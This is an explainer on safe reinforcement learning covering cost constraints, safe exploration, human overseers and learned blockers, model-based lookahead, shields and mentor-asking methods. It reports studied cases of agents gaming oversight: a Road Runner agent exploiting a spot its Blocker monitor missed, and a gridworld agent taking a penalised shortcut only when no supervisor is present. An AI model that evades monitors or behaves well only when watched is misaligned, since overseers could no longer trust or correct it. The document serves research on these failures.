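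A policy can still meet a limit on average cost while producing a rare, severe harm. In Safe RLHF, harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. If 999 responses have a cost of −1 and one terrible response has a cost of 500, the average is about −0.5, which meets a limit of zero. Replacing negative costs with zero stops the harmless responses from offsetting the terrible one and raises the average to 0.5, above the limit. This helps only if the cost model assigns higher costs to more harmful responses. If every harmful response has a cost of 1, the terrible response raises the average to only 0.001, and a limit of 0.01 permits ten such responses per 1,000.

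A separate limit for each prompt would prevent easy prompts from offsetting dangerous ones. But if a prompt leads to a terrible answer only once in 1,000 attempts, training may never sample that answer, in which case the estimated cost for the prompt stays at zero.

The Lagrangian update has the same trouble with rare events in any setting. Suppose an agent in the running example updates its multiplier λ after every 8 runs with a step size of 0.01, as Silva's full system does. Even if the agent always skips the precaution, more than 99 per cent of batches contain no disaster, and each of these lowers λ or leaves it at zero. On average λ rises by only 0.000005 per update, so it would need about a billion updates to reach 5,000. A step size a million times larger would cut this to about 1,000 updates, or 8,000 runs with around eight disasters. After that, λ would fall by 5 with every disaster-free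 batch, so the agent would soon return to skipping the precaution.

Checking that a trained agent meets the limit also takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 2,000, designers need about 6,000 runs without a disaster, and for a limit of 1 in a million they need about 3 million. Each run must last long enough for the disaster to appear, which is at least 500 steps in the running example.

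## Exploring without causing the disaster

An agent that learns by trial and error estimates a risk by taking the actions that might cause the disaster. In the running example, the agent needs roughly 3,000 skips for a good chance of encountering the loss, and that many skips cause three disasters on average. In a simulator, those disasters use only computing time, but in a real plant or on a real road, they are the harm the designers want to prevent. If the first one destroys the system, the agent cannot try again.

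In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the dilemma to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from its experience which is which, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. The agent needs outside help, such as a model of the environment, a list of unsafe states or someone to ask.

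*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints both during the initial learning period and in normal operation. In the paper's test, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal. It receives its distance from the nearest water at every step and has to stay out of the water from its first attempt on.

Safe exploration aims to prevent disasters during training, but the trained agent's preferences still depend on its objective. Suppose the designers in the running example prevent the agent from skipping the precaution during training. No disaster happens, but an agent with γ = 0.99 still prefers to skip the precaution and will do so once the block is removed. An agent with γ = 0.9999 has a reason to take the precaution, but it has learned from training only that doing so reduces its reward by 5.

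### A person who watches

The oldest protection is a human who can override the agent's actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* on three Atari games, defining certain outcomes as catastrophic. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

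In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It learned both games without a catastrophe, while an agent without oversight had more than 10,000 in each. The results were worse in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat an easy level and score more, and after 16 million frames it found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die because the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and Sastry's team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 1 in 10,000 frames, compared with a rate 50 times higher without oversight.

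The team also trained agents that received the penalty but could still take the catastrophic action, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker's protection attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the team froze its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve.

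They estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person would have to watch for 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. It takes only 166 observations to see an attempt because an agent that has just started learning attempts catastrophes often. If an agent already avoided most of them and attempted one in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where some ledges lie deep in the game, a person would have to watch for at least a year.

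All the catastrophes in these tests were "locally avoidable", meaning a person could prevent them at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues contrast this with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. In the running example, the person would have to intervene at the skip, 500 steps before the loss, when nothing on the screen looks wrong.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several later methods that try to make better use of each intervention. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how novel and how risky a situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be close to optimal. HIL-SERL stores corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Most of these systems still need someone to watch and decide when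 to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps the human as a backup.

### Looking ahead with a model

With a model of the environment, the agent can have many of its accidents in simulation. The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for one episode and store what happens.
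2. Retrain several neural networks that predict the next state.
3. Recalculate the penalty for unsafe states from the bound given earlier, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.
4. Simulate runs of 10 steps from stored states, and improve the policy on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated experience.

The designers have to list the unsafe states, such as a fallen robot. They don't have to know which earlier states make a fall inevitable, because the simulated runs reveal that.

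Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. An episode ended in a violation if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The team removed the bonus for staying upright that three of these tasks normally include, so that the reward would not already favour safety.

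The team compared SMBPO with a version that has no penalty and with four model-free methods. One of the model-free methods, Recovery RL, switches to a recovery policy when it estimates that the risk is high. Over five training runs per method, SMBPO earned returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. The team plots return against accumulated violations rather than reporting a count for each method. Without the penalty, the algorithm learned about as fast but had more violations. Larger penalties reduced violations and slowed learning.

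SMBPO doesn't prevent every accident. Its first data come from random actions, and its model has to learn how falls happen. The safety theorem also assumes that the agent plans for the worst of the predicted next states. In the experiments, the agent used the average prediction, because planning for the worst made it too cautious to explore.

A lookahead of 10 steps is enough for a robot that is about to fall, but a failure delayed by 500 steps would require much longer simulated runs and a far larger penalty. The model-free methods discounted future danger by a factor of 0.5 or 0.6 per step, so a fall 10 steps away kept at most 0.6 per cent of its weight. Part of SMBPO's advantage may come from their shorter horizon.

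A longer lookahead doesn't help either if the model has learned only from runs without a loss.

### Shields that override unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and forbids or replaces it if it is too risky. Engineers originally calculated shields from a simplified model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software for this approach that gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every training step. In a grid world with slippery ground near lava, the designers set the maximum risk to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the shield keeps the agent farther from the lava when the limit is lower. The shield's safety guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the environment.

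If no such model exists, the program can learn one, but then the shield can usually check only a short way ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot near a conveyor belt that leads into acid. A shield that looks two steps ahead lets the robot step onto the belt, and by the time the acid is within two steps, the robot can't get off. An earlier method, *latent shielding*, looked only 2 steps ahead in its grid worlds and 6 in its other tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) reports that it still reduced violations in the grid worlds sevenfold compared with an unshielded agent.

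Goodall and Belardinelli look further ahead by combining simulation with a safety critic, a network trained to estimate future violations. Before each action, the program simulates 512 runs of 15 steps under the agent's current policy, and the critic extends the check to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If at least 99 per cent of the runs look safe, the agent takes the action its own policy chose. Otherwise a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action. Experts have to label the unsafe states, but nobody has to supply a model of the environment.

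| Game | Shield | Best score | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | no | 34,753 | 11,726 |
| Assault | yes | 57,504 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | no | 11,400 | 15,697 |
| Seaquest | yes | 7,040 | 4,889 |

Violations fell by 27 per cent in Assault, where the player must not get hit or overheat the weapon, and by 69 per cent in Seaquest, where a submarine must also manage its oxygen. Thousands of violations remained because the shield also has to learn from them. Each agent trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences, especially in the scores.

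This shield would not help in the running example, because the loss lies far beyond its 30-step lookahead. A longer lookahead wouldn't be enough either. A shield that allows a 1 per cent risk will also allow a risk of 0.1 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time the disaster would not appear in any of the 512 simulated runs.

### A shield that doesn't discount violations

Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* (October 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The backup policy's objective penalises late violations as heavily as early ones. A shield permits an action if the probability of a later violation, assuming the backup policy takes over from the next step, is below that step's threshold. The thresholds for all steps add up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole run.

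With a limit of 1 in 2,000 per run and correct probabilities, the shield would forbid skipping in the running example. In practice, the program checks for violations only within a fixed number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any excessive risk shows up within that horizon. The shield misses disasters that come later, as with any hard horizon.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the designers must know. In the exact mode they know all the transition probabilities, and the agent is safe from the start of training. In the model-based mode the program estimates these probabilities by counting, and in the model-free mode it directly learns how risky each action is. The guarantee for the model-based mode requires a number of visits to every action in every state that grows with

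(horizon / tolerated error)²

For a horizon of 500 steps and an error of 1 in 2,000, this factor alone is a trillion. A trillion skips would cause a billion disasters on average. The bound covers the worst case, and a real task may need far fewer visits, but it shows that a program can't certify a rare risk from experience without first taking that risk.

In small tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, another method that knows all the probabilities.

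| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. Each method fell short of the required safety once, by no more than the measurement uncertainty. A version for larger problems learned to play Seaquest with few rule violations and earned more reward than two other safe methods. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. None of these results concerns a danger as rare as 1 in 1,000 and hundreds of steps away.

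### When the protection comes off

Designers may want to remove a shield after training because it slows the system down or needs a model they don't have in the field. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the effect of removing it on agents that played a two-player version of Snake. When the final games were played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did better than every agent that had trained with one. Those it beat included agents that had received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, the same penalty as for losing a game. When the final games were played with a shield, all the agents performed about equally well.

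*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too heavily on a shield that is removed suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that declines over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This is reasonable when those consequences are recoverable, but if one of them is an irreversible disaster, it allows the trials that the shield was meant to prevent.

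RECREG instead teaches the task policy about blocked actions by assigning them a value of 0. This requires rewards that are never negative, because in the running example a blocked skip with a value of 0 would look better than a precaution with a return of −5. If the designers add 5 to the reward at every step of an endless run, the precaution is worth 495 at γ = 0.99 and the blocked skip is still worth 0, so the agent learns to prefer the precaution. If learning then stopped, the agent would keep this preference without the shield. If it kept learning without the shield, it would find that skipping is worth about 499.9.

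An agent can also learn to behave well only under supervision. In another test by Leike and colleagues, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30 only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, but it earns the most reward by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away.

### Asking a mentor

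A mentor can tell the agent what to do before it has tried anything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that meets a new situation at every step and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent should be nearly as safe as the mentor and ask less often over time.

Their objective has no discount factor. At each step t, the payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret over T steps is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

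regret = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action)

Π means the product over all steps, and x_t is the situation at step t. An action that lowers one payoff from 1 to 0.999 lowers the chance of survival by the same factor whether this happens at step 1 or step 1,000,000.

To use this measure in the running example, we have to count the risk when the agent skips the precaution, not when the loss occurs. The formula compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. By step 500, a mentor in the agent's place could no longer prevent the loss either, so counting the risk there would add nothing to the regret. The agent doesn't need to know any of these numbers, since it never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions. The delay between the skip and the loss therefore doesn't slow its learning. If the mentor takes the precaution, the agent can copy it at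 once, without first skipping it 3,000 times.

Asking a mentor for help is not enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause one if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks at most 1,000 times in a million steps. It must guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but these risks accumulate, and the chance of completing the run without a catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000.

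The main theorem gives a positive result under further assumptions. One is local generalisation: the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For any situations x and x′, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, as measured by its dimension d. Depending on which standard measure of dimension is finite, the situations either can be arbitrary or must not be too concentrated in a small region, as quantified by a number σ.

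The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations. The learner predicts the mentor's action and sometimes asks at random to check itself. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks. With two possible actions and situations described by n numbers, the expected regret is at most a constant times

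(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

This goes to zero as the planned length of the run, T, grows. The number of requests grows more slowly than T, roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a request also goes to zero.

Both improve very slowly. If ten numbers describe a situation and the run lasts a million steps, the main term for the requests is about 720,000, before other factors increase it. The guarantee also only compares the agent with the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe per step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps without one, yet an agent that matches this performance has no regret.

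The product measures only safety, so it is the same whether a precaution gives up 5 units of reward or 5,000. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards. It compares the agent's total undiscounted reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts on their own from there, so an agent that enters Hell at the first step keeps falling further behind a mentor in Heaven. Under similar assumptions, and with the same kind of algorithm, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent.

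Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the bound on average regret requires a run about 4 million times as long. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of requests.

The agent in this method doesn't look ahead at all, so the foresight has to come from a person, as in MONA. A mentor who knows about the loss at step 500 can teach the agent the precaution in a single demonstration, but a mentor who doesn't know about the loss will demonstrate skipping the precaution.
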